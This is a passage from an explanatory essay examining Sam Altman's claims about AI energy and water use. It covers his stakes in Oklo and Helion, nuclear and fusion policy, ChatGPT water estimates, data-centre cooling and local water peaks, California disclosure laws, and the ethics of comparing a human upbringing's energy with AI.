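Altman took Oklo public through a company of his own. In 2023, Oklo expected its first reactor to run in 2026 or 2027 (Fortune's *Sam Altman just took a nuclear energy startup public for $500 million*). American regulators had rejected its first licence application in January 2022 because it lacked safety information. By late 2026, construction in Idaho had reached the structural steel stage, and Oklo was aiming to finish its first complete fuel assembly in 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Oklo Inc Earnings*. That summer, the company had told investors that it had enough fuel to run the 75 MW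 reactor at full power but wasn't ready to give the project's total cost (StatementDog's *Oklo Inc. (OKLO) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*).

Dalton (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo* that Altman stepped down to avoid a conflict of interest before the company discussed supplying OpenAI. Oklo said it might work with leading AI companies, "including potentially with OpenAI". PortfolioSavvy, which compiles securities filings, lists him as holding 6.65 million shares shortly before he stepped down.

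Helion matters much more to his finances. Altman put $375 million into it in 2021. In May 2026 he testified that he owned about a third of the company, in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused him and other OpenAI leaders of enriching themselves. *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) reported that investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion in June 2026, nearly three times its previous value. If Altman neither bought nor sold shares, his stake would have risen to roughly $4.6 billion.

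Altman also helped bring OpenAI and Helion together. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The companies signed a first agreement in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and didn't sign it. Under questioning, he said his recusal covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms, GeekWire reported. He also said that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that he didn't know the details of the second agreement.

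The two companies have discussed quantities that look impossible on the proposed dates. OpenAI might receive 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035, beginning with a guaranteed 12.5% of Helion's output, according to an Axios report cited by Lamba (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*. If 5 GW were 12.5% of the total, Helion would have to produce

5 GW ÷ 0.125 = 40 GW

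in 2030, about two-fifths of the capacity of all American nuclear power stations. Its first plant, Orion, is meant to supply Microsoft with about 50 MW from 2028, so 40 GW would take 800 plants of that size. Helion's test machine has reached 150 million degrees Celsius, above the 100 million or so that Fortune gives as the minimum for commercial fusion. But no company has yet shown that fusion can produce electricity at a commercial price. In September 2026 even the 2028 date came into doubt, when Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported that Helion was quietly hedging on it. A week later Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty over fusion startup’s Microsoft*, also described the timeline as uncertain.

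None of this shows that Altman's call was wrong. The case for low-carbon electricity rests on what gas and coal do to the climate, whatever shares he owns. He was also backing both companies seven years before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that he believed in nuclear power before he had much to gain from it. His answer in New Delhi included wind and solar, in which he has much less at stake. Fortune (2024) put his investment in the solar company Exowatt at under $20 million. If anything, moving "very quickly" would favour wind and solar over his nuclear companies, neither of which had a working power plant.

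His interests matter more where listeners have to rely on his judgement. Outsiders can check how long Vogtle took, but they can't easily check whether Helion was a good deal for OpenAI or how soon fusion will work. Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, according to Reuters, so he could gain personally from a contract that was too generous to Helion. An agreement could make Helion look more valuable to investors even if Helion supplied no electricity under it. A committee of the House of Representatives raised this concern in a letter to Altman on 8 May 2026, and ten Republican state attorneys general asked the securities regulator to look into his conduct. Neither action establishes that he did anything improper.

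### Government policy and company contracts

The United States government has supported nuclear power but is withdrawing support from wind and solar, which could be built sooner. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders that set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050 and told the regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. At Vogtle's cost per kilowatt, the extra 300 GW would cost about $4.8 trillion, so the goal makes sense only if later reactors are much cheaper. A law passed in July 2025 ends the main tax credits for wind and solar projects that neither started construction by 4 July 2026 nor enter service by the end of 2027, while new reactors can qualify for years longer.

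Support for fusion is inconsistent too. ARPA-E (2026), the government agency that funds early energy research, committed $135 million to fusion over 18 months, the most in its history. But the White House had just proposed cutting the agency's budget by $150 million, or 43%, according to ANS's *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization* (2026). That would leave about $200 million a year, nearly half of which would go to fusion. The same proposal would cut the Department of Energy's main fusion programme by 6% and its nuclear energy office by 9%. In October 2026 the Commerce Department planned to invest $175 million in Helion, its largest sum yet for one fusion company, according to Stenlund's *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (2026). The money comes from a law meant to support the chip industry.

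India, where Altman was speaking, had changed its nuclear law two months earlier. The SHANTI Act of December 2025 lets private companies own and run nuclear power stations, previously a state monopoly, and relaxes the liability rules that had kept foreign suppliers away. The government wants 100 GW of nuclear capacity by 2047, up from about 9 GW, so India would have to add more than 4 GW a year. It added over 30 GW of solar capacity in 2025. Solar panels there produce only about a fifth of their full power on average, but the new capacity would still average about 6 GW of output.

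Technology companies have signed many nuclear contracts since 2024, and some of them add no electricity:

| Buyer | Plant | Size | Is the electricity additional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Yes, a restart |
| Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa | about 600 MW | Yes, a restart |
| Google | New small reactors from Kairos Power | up to 500 MW by 2035 | Yes, if Kairos builds them |
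| Meta | Oklo's planned campus in Ohio | up to 1.2 GW | Yes, if Oklo builds it |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | about 1.1 GW | Only if the plant would otherwise close |
| Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 1.9 GW | No, already running |

When Amazon buys power from a reactor that was already supplying the grid, other customers have to get theirs elsewhere, often from gas. This lowers Amazon's reported emissions but may not lower total emissions. The contracts for new reactors could do more good, since a guaranteed buyer makes it easier to borrow the money to build them. None of those reactors will produce much power before the 2030s.

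### Using less electricity instead

Altman assumed that supply should grow to meet demand. An alternative is to build fewer data centres, which is faster than anything in the table of building times because it requires no turbines, permits or power lines. It would also leave more clean electricity for other uses. A new solar farm that powers a data centre can't also replace a coal plant, so even a data centre that runs entirely on clean power may delay the closure of a polluting power station elsewhere.

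Before Altman spoke in New Delhi, Cowen had wondered whether very capable AI might not need so much computing. Altman replied that he was sure developers could make smart models with much less, but he expected a rebound effect to keep demand growing. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that meeting all of the demand is worthwhile.

Two other replies are stronger. First, a company that holds back on its own may achieve little, because while chips are scarce its rivals will buy the ones it leaves. Restraint would have to come from rules or prices that apply to everyone, such as a carbon tax or a limit on new grid connections. Second, large buyers can increase the supply of clean power. Constellation closed the reactor at Three Mile Island in 2019 because it was losing money, and decided to reopen it once Microsoft agreed to buy its output for twenty years. The reactor would probably have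 stayed shut without the demand from AI.

A middle course is for data centres to use less electricity only when the grid is short of it. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power stations if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25% at the busiest times. That equals about 22 hours a year at full power. By the earlier calculation, switching Abilene off for 22 hours would waste about $16 million of equipment time. The gas plant beside it costs $25 million a year before fuel, if its $500 million price is spread over twenty years.

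## ChatGPT's water use

Altman called the worry about AI's electricity use fair, but *Sam Altman AI Water Claims Fact-Check* quotes him in the interview as calling the worry about its water use "totally fake". He said in New Delhi that a ChatGPT query doesn't use 17 gallons of water, that data centres no longer use evaporative cooling, and that there is therefore nothing to worry about. He was right about the 17 gallons but wrong about cooling in data centres generally, though OpenAI's flagship site does recirculate its cooling water. Nobody needs to worry about the water used for an ordinary chat, but some of the towns that supply data centres with water do have a problem on hot days.

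### Seventeen gallons and the published estimates

The essay in which Altman gave 0.34 Wh per query also gave a figure for water, 0.000085 gallons, or "roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon" (quoted in Willison (2025)). That is about 0.32 millilitres (mL), and

17 ÷ 0.000085 = 200,000.

The claim that Altman rejected is therefore 200,000 times his own figure. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but every published estimate is far below 17 gallons, including those that critics of the industry use:

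| Estimate | Water per query | How many times higher 17 gallons is | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini prompt | 0.26 mL | 250,000 | Cooling at the data centre |
| Altman, average ChatGPT query | 0.32 mL | 200,000 | Not explained |
| Academic estimate for GPT-3 | 17 mL | 3,800 | Cooling and electricity generation |
| Mistral, 400-token answer | 45 mL | 1,400 | A life-cycle assessment |
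| "A bottle per email", GPT-4 | about 500 mL | 130 | Cooling and electricity generation |

A query that used 17 gallons of water would also need an implausibly large amount of electricity. Cooling an average American data centre and generating its electricity together use up about 3.7 litres of water per kWh. At that rate, the query would need about 17 kWh, enough to run an average American home for more than half a day.

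Nobody seems to have traced the 17-gallon figure to a source. Someone may have garbled the statistic that American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, but this is only a guess. Altman's account of the rumour also varies. In September 2026 he described it as running a shower for six hours, which would use over 700 gallons at two gallons a minute. The claim newspapers printed, one bottle per email, is much harder to dismiss as insane.

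### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates vary partly because they include different uses of water. *Direct water use* happens at the data centre itself, mostly for cooling. *Indirect water use* happens elsewhere, in generating the data centre's electricity or making its chips. An estimate also has to specify whether it measures withdrawal or consumption. *Withdrawal* is all the water taken from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. *Consumption* is the part that isn't returned, usually because it evaporates. A power station that pumps river water past its pipes and returns it slightly warmer withdraws a lot but consumes little. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that generating one kWh in the United States withdraws about 43.8 litres of water on average and consumes about 3.1. It also gives an average direct consumption of 0.55 litres per kWh for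 Microsoft's American data centres.

Applying these averages to one query of 0.34 Wh gives three very different results:

| What counts | Calculation | Water per query |
|---|---|---|
| Direct consumption | 0.34 Wh × 0.55 L per kWh | 0.2 mL |
| Direct consumption plus consumption for electricity | 0.34 Wh × (0.55 + 3.14) L per kWh | 1.3 mL |
| Withdrawal for electricity | 0.34 Wh × 43.8 L per kWh | 15 mL |

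None of these includes making the chips, for which manufacturers publish little data.

Google's figure of 0.26 mL per Gemini prompt covers only cooling water, as *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out. Google described it as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of up to 50 mL, which also included water used by power stations. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who worked on those estimates, called the comparison misleading (Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*). Ren is right that the figures cover different water uses, but Google's is still much lower when the same uses are counted. For cooling alone, Li and colleagues estimated 2.2 mL per GPT-3 request, about eight times Google's figure. Adding the water used to generate electricity, at the American average, brings the totals to about 1 mL for a Gemini prompt and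 17 mL for a GPT-3 request.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* gives the highest figure from a company, 45 mL of water for a 400-token answer, excluding the user's device. The figure comes from a life-cycle assessment, which can also count water used to make equipment. Without knowing how much energy an answer uses, outsiders can't tell how much of the 45 mL comes from counting more uses of water and how much from less efficient machines.

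Altman didn't say which uses of water his figure covers. Dividing his 0.000085 gallons (0.32 mL) by his 0.34 Wh gives exactly a quarter of a gallon per kWh, or 0.95 litres. Such a round number suggests that somebody multiplied the energy by a standard factor instead of measuring the water. The factor is close to Google's figure for cooling water and less than a third of what American power stations consume per kWh, so Altman's figure probably leaves out the water used to generate electricity.

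### The bottle of water per email

Li and colleagues began with GPT-3. For a request with up to 800 words of input and an answer of 150 to 300 words, they assumed 4 Wh, and multiplied this by the water used per kWh:

0.004 kWh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14) L per kWh ≈ 17 mL.

The factor of 1.17 accounts for the electricity the building uses beyond its servers. On this estimate, a half-litre bottle would cover about 30 requests, ranging from about 10 in Washington state to 70 in Ireland. The paper summarised this as a bottle for every 10 to 50 answers.

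In September 2024 the Washington Post reported that GPT-4 used a whole bottle to write a single 100-word email. The newspaper had its numbers from Ren, and the main change was the energy, which had risen from 4 Wh to 140 Wh:

0.14 kWh × (0.55 + 3.14) L per kWh ≈ 0.52 L.

Ren didn't publish how he calculated the 140 Wh figure. In *I might have found the specific way*, Masley tries to reconstruct the method from a podcast. Ren said on it that writing two emails with GPT-4 took as much energy as driving a Tesla for a mile. Ren explained that he had scaled up from small open models. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, about 26 times as many as Meta's Llama-3-70B, and multiplying the smaller model's energy by 26 gives almost exactly 140 Wh. But GPT-4 reportedly used only about 280 billion parameters for each token, so the multiplier should have been about 4. The Llama measurements also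 came from a test setup far less efficient than a busy commercial service. Masley concludes that the bottle estimate was 50 to 250 times too large. His reconstruction is plausible but unconfirmed, and some of the errors he multiplies together may overlap.

Masley told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that Ren, who originated the estimate, now disagrees with it entirely, and that current models use roughly thirty times less water per prompt. Masley lists news outlets that were still repeating the estimate in February 2026.

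Masley also objects that such estimates include water that evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs. Washington state gets about 65% of its electricity from dams, and this evaporation makes up most of the estimated 47.5 mL for a GPT-3 request there. Without it, the figure would be about 5.5 mL. The water would evaporate whether or not anyone used a chatbot, so it shouldn't count if the test of additional energy is applied to water. Masley estimates that reservoirs account for about half of the water consumed by American electricity generation.

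The estimate of one bottle of water per email is now roughly right for a coding-agent prompt. Hausfather's figure of 150 Wh per prompt is almost the same as the 140 Wh that Ren had assumed for an email. At 3.7 litres per kWh, a coding-agent prompt uses about 0.55 litres of water, most of it at power stations. About 116 prompts would use 17 gallons, and Hausfather sent more prompts than that in an average week.

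### Evaporative and closed-loop cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, which a data centre removes in two stages. First, air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips. If the liquid circulates through sealed pipes, the system is called a *closed loop* and loses hardly any water. The building then releases the heat outdoors, and most of the water loss happens at this stage.

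In a cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates and carries heat away. Operators must replace that water and, after about three to ten cycles, flush out the rest before minerals build up. Li and colleagues put evaporation at 1 to 9 litres per kWh of server energy. Other data centres cool with outside air and evaporate water only when the air is too hot, for example above 85°F (29°C). A *dry cooler* works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air over sealed pipes, and evaporates no water.

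A data centre can therefore have a closed loop around its chips and still evaporate water outside. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a new data centre in Indiana that has reserved 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather, although its owner advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water.

Altman's "we don't do that" is false as a statement about the industry. In the industry count that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence found that 56% of data centres still use some evaporation. That figure includes sites that evaporate water on only a few days a year, so it doesn't mean that 56% of cooling is evaporative.

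The statement fits OpenAI's newest site better. At Abilene, the closed loop needs 8 million gallons of city water for its initial fill, about twelve Olympic swimming pools. Cooling towers for the site's 824 MW of computing equipment would evaporate that much in about a day and a half, or more than 5 million gallons a day, even at 1 litre per kWh. Most of Abilene's water use is probably indirect, through electricity generation. If the site drew its full 1.2 GW from the Texas grid, power stations would evaporate about 10 million gallons a day to supply it, at the 1.29 litres per kWh that Li and colleagues give for Texas. Wind farms use almost no water, so the actual amount depends on which plants are running.

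OpenAI also runs its models in data centres that belong to Microsoft, which for years supplied nearly all of its computing. Li and colleagues collected Microsoft's figures for direct consumption at each location:

| Microsoft location | Direct water consumption per kWh |
|---|---|
| Arizona | 1.63 L |
| Washington state | 0.95 L |
| Illinois | 0.74 L |
| Texas | 0.25 L |
| Iowa | 0.14 L |
| Ireland | 0.02 L |

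These numbers are several years old. Microsoft has since reported an average of 0.27 litres per kWh for 2025, down from 2.3 in the early 2000s, and says its new design for AI data centres uses no water for cooling once it is running (Silicon Canals). That average is low, but it would be close to zero if Microsoft had stopped evaporating water. Altman's own figure of 0.95 litres is more than three times as high, and makes little sense as a figure for cooling if OpenAI had already stopped evaporating water. OpenAI has not published which data centres handle ChatGPT's queries, so outsiders can't tell how much of the service runs without evaporation.

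Cooling without evaporation takes more electricity. Han and colleagues cite company figures showing that water-cooled data centres use 25–35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. Over a whole year the difference is smaller. In Nevada, a data centre that mainly avoids evaporation has an energy overhead ratio 6–10% higher than that of another site run by the same company. Li and colleagues warn that dry cooling could make total water stress worse, because power stations use water to generate the extra electricity. If the difference is as large as in Nevada, generating that electricity would consume roughly 0.2 to 0.35 litres of water for each kWh of computing, less than the litre or more that a cooling tower evaporates. Dry cooling would therefore usually reduce total water use, the concern Altman called fake, but it increases electricity use, which he called a fair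 concern. It adds to demand on hot afternoons, when grids have the least spare capacity.

### National totals

The water used directly by American data centres of all kinds tripled from 5.6 billion gallons in 2014 to about 17 billion in 2023, according to a study cited in *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (Becker, 2026). This increase contrasts with Altman's statement that the worry about water "used to be true". Direct use is projected to reach roughly 40 to 74 billion gallons in 2028, according to a federal assessment.

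Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 64 billion litres of water directly and 799 billion litres indirectly in 2023, according to Live in the Future's *AI water crisis*. The indirect use is about 12 litres at power stations for every litre at a data centre, or about 6 if evaporation from reservoirs is excluded.

People who think the issue is exaggerated point out that data centres use a small share of the nation's water. Masley, in a passage Willison quotes, puts it at about 0.2% of freshwater consumption in 2023, and most data centres were not running AI then. At Altman's figure of 0.000085 gallons per prompt, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day use about 78 million gallons a year, less than 0.5% of the 17 billion gallons that data centres use. If his figure is ten times too low, the share is still under 5%.

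Some of the alarming totals also count withdrawal, which readers easily mistake for consumption. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. They expected only 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres of that to evaporate. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) repeats the larger range as AI's "water footprint" without mentioning that it is withdrawal.

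Xylem and Global Water Intelligence expect AI's annual water use to grow by about 30 trillion litres by 2050. Making chips accounts for about 25 trillion of the increase and generating electricity for about 3.4 trillion, which leaves around 5% for everything else, including cooling. If the forecast is right, even ending evaporative cooling entirely would hardly change the total. The forecast's present-day figure for electricity works out at nearly 40 litres per kWh, so it too must count withdrawal.

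### Local shortages and the hottest days

A national average doesn't show how data centres' water use affects a town with a small reservoir. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the industry's water use when researchers weight each litre by local scarcity. A Bloomberg investigation, cited by the information technology association ISACA, found that about two-thirds of the American data centres built or planned since 2022 are in areas that already had high water stress.

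Ren's more recent work with Han and colleagues looks at the single hottest day of the year instead of the annual total. A water utility has to build pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. The *peaking factor* is that day's use divided by the average day's. It is usually between 1.5 and 2.5 for a public water system's customers, but 3 to over 30 for data centres, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). A Microsoft site in Wisconsin expects to use only 23,000 gallons on an average day but asked for 700,000 gallons at its peak:

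700,000 ÷ 23,000 ≈ 30.

Large data centres in West Des Moines, Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-4, use over four times as much water in their peak month as in an average month, and their daily use must be even higher on the peak day. Iowa's low yearly average of 0.14 litres per kWh does not show these peaks.

Data centres also return less of the water they take than other customers of public water systems do. They evaporate about 75% of it, compared with about 12% for other customers. Han and colleagues estimate that by 2030 data centres could account for 0.6–1.1% of the water that American public water systems withdraw, but 4–7% of the water that those systems' customers consume.

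Multiplying expected average use by the peaking factors gives the new capacity that utilities would need between 2024 and 2030. If data centres keep using as much water per kWh as in 2024, utilities would need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day, at a cost of $7 billion to $58 billion. Han and colleagues compare this with New York City's supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day, which makes the demand sound larger than it is because the data centre figure is a peak and New York's is an average. If the industry cuts its water use per kWh by 10% a year, the requirement falls to between 227 and 604 million gallons a day. It would fall further if more operators chose dry cooling.

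The local examples are stronger evidence than the national total. A hundred-megawatt data centre with evaporative cooling typically needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at its peak. In the last federal survey, from 2006, the average American water system had enough spare capacity to treat another 0.72 million gallons a day. In Newton County, Georgia, a data centre asked for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority replied that "we just don't have the water". The Indiana site may have to wait until 2031 for its full 8 million gallons, because the project that will supply it takes about six years and costs more than $1 billion.

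AI companies can easily afford such projects, and some have agreed to pay for them. One has promised up to $400 million for public water systems near its new sites in Louisiana. But money doesn't speed up the work much, since finding and developing a new water source can take twenty years. A town that commits its spare capacity to a data centre may also have none left for new houses or other employers, even if the data centre hardly uses it for eleven months of the year. Han and colleagues recommend that companies report their peak use and pay for enough new capacity to leave the town with as much to spare as before. Altman's per-query figures don't account for these effects of building data centres.

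### Thirty-eight thousand queries per almond

Altman returned to the subject on a podcast released on 1 September 2026, saying that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond in California. He said he was "doing this from memory" and might be wrong, but that the number was close (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*).

The number appears to be his 2025 figure in another form:

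38,000 × 0.000085 gallons = 3.23 gallons, or about 12 litres.

One published estimate is that growing a single California almond takes 12 litres of water. Dividing that by Altman's old figure for water use per query gives about 38,000 queries, so the comparison adds no new information about ChatGPT, although OpenAI had changed its models several times since he gave that figure.

Altman also said that the comparison used "total true water accounting", not just the water in one data centre. That is probably wrong, because his 2025 figure seems to cover only cooling. Keeping the almond at 12 litres and changing the estimate for the query gives:

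| Water per request | Requests per almond |
|---|---|
| Altman's figure, 0.32 mL | 38,000 |
| 0.34 Wh query with electricity generation, 1.3 mL | about 9,800 |
| GPT-3 request with electricity generation, 17 mL | about 720 |
| Mistral answer, 45 mL | about 270 |
| Coding agent prompt of 150 Wh, 0.55 L | about 22 |

For someone who asks ChatGPT a few questions a day, Altman's point would hold even if his estimate were a hundred times too low, because growing a handful of almonds would still take more water than weeks of ordinary chat.

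Ordinary ChatGPT conversations use little water even in total, although Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* argues that tiny amounts become massive when 900 million people use the service every week. By Altman's figure, 2.5 billion prompts a day use as much water as growing about 66,000 almonds, or around 80 kg. By Mistral's figure, they use as much as growing about 11 tonnes of almonds a day, or 4,000 tonnes a year, which is still well under 1% of California's harvest. The article's argument that local water stress matters more than global averages is stronger, because farms mostly irrigate with untreated water, while data centres mostly take drinking water from public systems and need the most of it on the hottest days.

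Experts whom Becker interviewed said that nobody can verify Altman's number from public information. Ren said it depends on factors such as the data centre's location, the outdoor temperature, the type of cooling and the length of the answer. Michael Kiparsky, who directs a water institute at the University of California, Berkeley, said there was no published data for California. The arithmetic probably explains the 38,000, but it doesn't confirm Altman's figure of 0.000085 gallons.

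Altman also said on the podcast that a very large modern data centre uses as much water as an office building. Microsoft's Wisconsin site fits this comparison on an average day, when it uses 23,000 gallons, enough for about 1,900 office workers at 12 gallons each. But on its peak day it could need as much water as 58,000 office workers use, and the town has to build its water system to meet that demand.

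### Disclosure laws

*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* reports that fewer than a third of operators measure how much water they use per kWh, so many could not publish good figures even if they wanted to. Lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta persuaded the European Commission to keep data on individual companies' water use secret, according to an investigation described in *AI is thirsty* (Kapanadze, 2026).

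California's legislature passed a water disclosure bill by Diane Papan, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He wrote that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" without knowing how they would affect businesses and their customers. Papan tried again in 2026 with two bills. Assembly Bill 2619 requires data centre operators to report their water sources and their estimated or actual use when they seek business permits, and the State Senate approved it by 30 votes to 9, according to KALW's *Lawmakers approve new requirements for data centers* (2026). Assembly Bill 2469 bars local governments from approving a new or expanded data centre unless the developer discloses its water plans. The developer must also pay for any new pipes, treatment or storage the site needs.

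The technology industry opposed both bills, which were awaiting Newsom's decision when Altman made his remark about almonds. Newsom signed them on 21 September 2026, along with five other bills on data centres. Ortiz (2026), in *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*, attributes the change partly to growing public anger about data centres. Three of the seven laws require disclosure of water and other resource use, three move the cost of electricity infrastructure from households to data centres, and one ends exemptions from environmental review. Developers will have to tell local governments and water suppliers how much water they expect to use, where it will come from and how they will manage in a drought (Xinhua, *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules*, 2026).

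These rules address the local problem, because a town will know what a data centre needs before approving it and won't have to pay for the pipes. They will do less to settle the argument about almonds, because they cover sites in California, while the best-documented OpenAI and Microsoft sites are in Texas, Iowa and Wisconsin. Calculating the water used per ChatGPT query would also require knowing how many queries each site processes, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

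## The public reaction and the moral objection

People angered by the New Delhi interview mostly objected to Altman's line about training a human, and few were angry about water. NDTV reported that social media users called the line "evil", "dystopian" and "anti-human".

### How the clip spread

The X account Chief Nerd posted its clip and shortened quotation on Saturday 21 February, and Tom's Hardware built an article around that post. By Monday the remark had reached blogs, discussion sites and the Australian news site news.com.au, which published *World Can't Believe CEO's 'Evil' Comment* (Blair, 2026). Matteo Wong's essay in The Atlantic came out the same week, and The Irish Times ran its column on 1 March. In July the technology site TechRadar used the line as a quote of the day.

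Altman's words changed as outlets repeated them. Blair quotes him as saying that people need a long time before they can be "productive in the workplace", but in NDTV's much fuller version of the answer, he says only "before you get smart". Blair also quotes him as saying "If we did that calculation" just before the claim that AI has caught up, which makes the claim depend on counting human evolution. Tom's Hardware uses the same five words as its own guess at his reasoning, so somebody probably mistook a paraphrase for a quotation. *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*, Afifi-Sabet's TechRadar piece, ends the quotation with "before you get started". It also reports him as arguing that humans are deeply inefficient and that one should compare the total energy it takes to create a human expert and a machine expert, though he said neither in the exchange.

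Some of these changes make the remark sound worse. "Productive in the workplace" reduces childhood to preparation for a job, which many critics accused Altman of doing. But misquotation can't explain all of the anger, because Wong quotes the answer almost in full and still objects to it.

### Critics and defenders

Sridhar Vembu was the most prominent critic from the technology industry. He co-founded the Indian software company Zoho, is its chief scientist, and attended the summit, according to The American Bazaar. He wrote on X that he didn't want to see a world where people "equate a piece of technology to a human being". He added that technology should not dominate people's lives and should "quietly recede into the background".

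Others were blunter. Matt Stoller, a researcher, wrote that Altman was saying "a really big spreadsheet and a baby are morally equivalent". One Reddit user quoted by NDTV thought Altman didn't understand that human life has any value beyond a cost-benefit analysis. Another was reminded of an argument with someone who thought healthcare should not be for everyone, because not everyone is essential. A comment rated "Insightful" under Slashdot's *Sam Altman Would Like To Remind You That Humans Use a Lot* (2026) accused him of wanting to destroy the planet "for bragging rights". News sites tend to pick the angriest posts, so it is hard to tell from their coverage how many people agreed.

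The reports name several critics but no defenders. Blair says that Altman's supporters took the remark as a limited technical point about how to count energy, and didn't think he was judging what people are worth. They also said that AI will save lives in medicine and improve people's lives as earlier inventions have. That may well be true, but it is a reason to build AI, and its strength doesn't depend on Altman's comparison.

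The narrow reading deserves more attention, and even some critics accept part of it. The Irish Times columnist calls the argument "fairly banal" in one sense, because Altman is defending the energy used by a technology he thinks will transform society. Tom's Hardware notes that he also called for more sustainable energy, which the clip left out.

### Comparing a person with a machine

Vembu, Stoller and Wong all object that Altman put people and machines on the same level. For Wong, the details of the comparison matter less than the fact that Altman made it at all, since making it suggests that he "views people and machines on equal terms" (Kritik Bakis reposted the essay). Set out in steps, the objection is:

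1. Altman compared the energy a person uses with the energy a machine uses.
2. Anyone who compares a person with a machine treats the two as equal in worth.
3. People and machines are not equal in worth.
4. So Altman was wrong to make the comparison.

The second step is false. A cyclist uses roughly 25 food calories per kilometre, or about 30 Wh. A petrol car that needs 6 litres per 100 km uses about 530 Wh per kilometre, and an electric scooter perhaps 15 Wh. A transport planner can compare all three without having an opinion on whether cyclists matter more than scooters. The scooter uses less energy than the cyclist, just as Altman thinks ChatGPT probably uses less than a person to answer a question, but nobody concludes that we should value scooters above cyclists.

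Altman's critics also compare the energy use of humans and AI. Wong compares the energy used by brains and AI models shortly before objecting that Altman compared people with chatbots at all. Afifi-Sabet cites detractors who replied to Altman that the brain runs on about 20 watts. If comparing the two were demeaning in itself, these replies would be demeaning as well.

Still, people can say true things in a demeaning way. Suppose a manager opens a meeting about redundancies by telling the staff that a robot would use less energy than they do. They would be right to resent it, even though he hasn't said they are worth no more than a robot, because his remark shows what he thinks about when he looks at them. Wong hears something like this in Altman's remark. But Altman was answering a question about phone charges, in which someone else had already brought up a chatbot's energy use.

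Wong also sees the remark as part of a habit in the AI industry, and gives another example: Anthropic studies whether its chatbot Claude might be conscious or feel distress, and lets it end persistently abusive conversations. But wondering whether something can suffer doesn't require thinking it equal to a person. Most countries have laws against animal cruelty, and few people who support those laws think animals matter as much as people.

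The cyclist example doesn't justify all of Altman's comparison, however. The planner's table includes only the food the cyclist burns on the road. It would be very odd to add everything she ate as a child on the grounds that it takes twenty years to produce a cyclist.

### Whether childhood is a cost of production

Altman did bring in the childhood food, and Tom's Hardware reports that some commentators found it dehumanizing to reduce childhood, learning and growth to their energy inputs. The line in One Foot Tsunami about the point of our existence makes the same complaint. The argument behind it is stronger than the complaint about comparing:

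1. Energy is an input to a product only if somebody uses it for the sake of that product.
2. Parents feed a child for the child's own sake.
3. So the child's food is not an input to the answers she may give as an adult.
4. The upbringing argument counts it as one.

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant distinguished between things that have a *price* and things that have *dignity*. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant thought that persons have dignity because they are capable of acting morally, and that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end, someone for whose sake we do things.

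Kant objects to using people merely as means, which still allows the ordinary ways people use one another. A client who asks a tax adviser a question uses her to get an answer, but he does her no wrong if he also treats her as a person with a life of her own. Her answer has a price in Kant's sense, which means that something equivalent can replace it. If ChatGPT would give the client the same answer, he can take either, and it is reasonable to ask which uses less energy. Kant's distinction therefore doesn't count against the answer-only argument.

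The upbringing argument goes further, since it counts the energy from twenty years of her life as part of the energy used for her answers. This is wrong because that energy would not have been wasted if she had never answered anything. If a company uses 100 GWh to train a model and deletes it before anyone can use it, the electricity was wasted, apart from whatever the researchers learned. If a girl eats 17 MWh of food over twenty years and dies before she has advised a single client, her death is a terrible loss, but nobody would say that her dinners were wasted, because their purpose was to keep her alive and they did.

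A defender could reply that parents add up the cost of raising children when they plan a family, and governments do the same when they set child benefits. These calculations are harmless, and the objection doesn't apply to them. It applies only to treating a childhood as an expense of producing tax advice.

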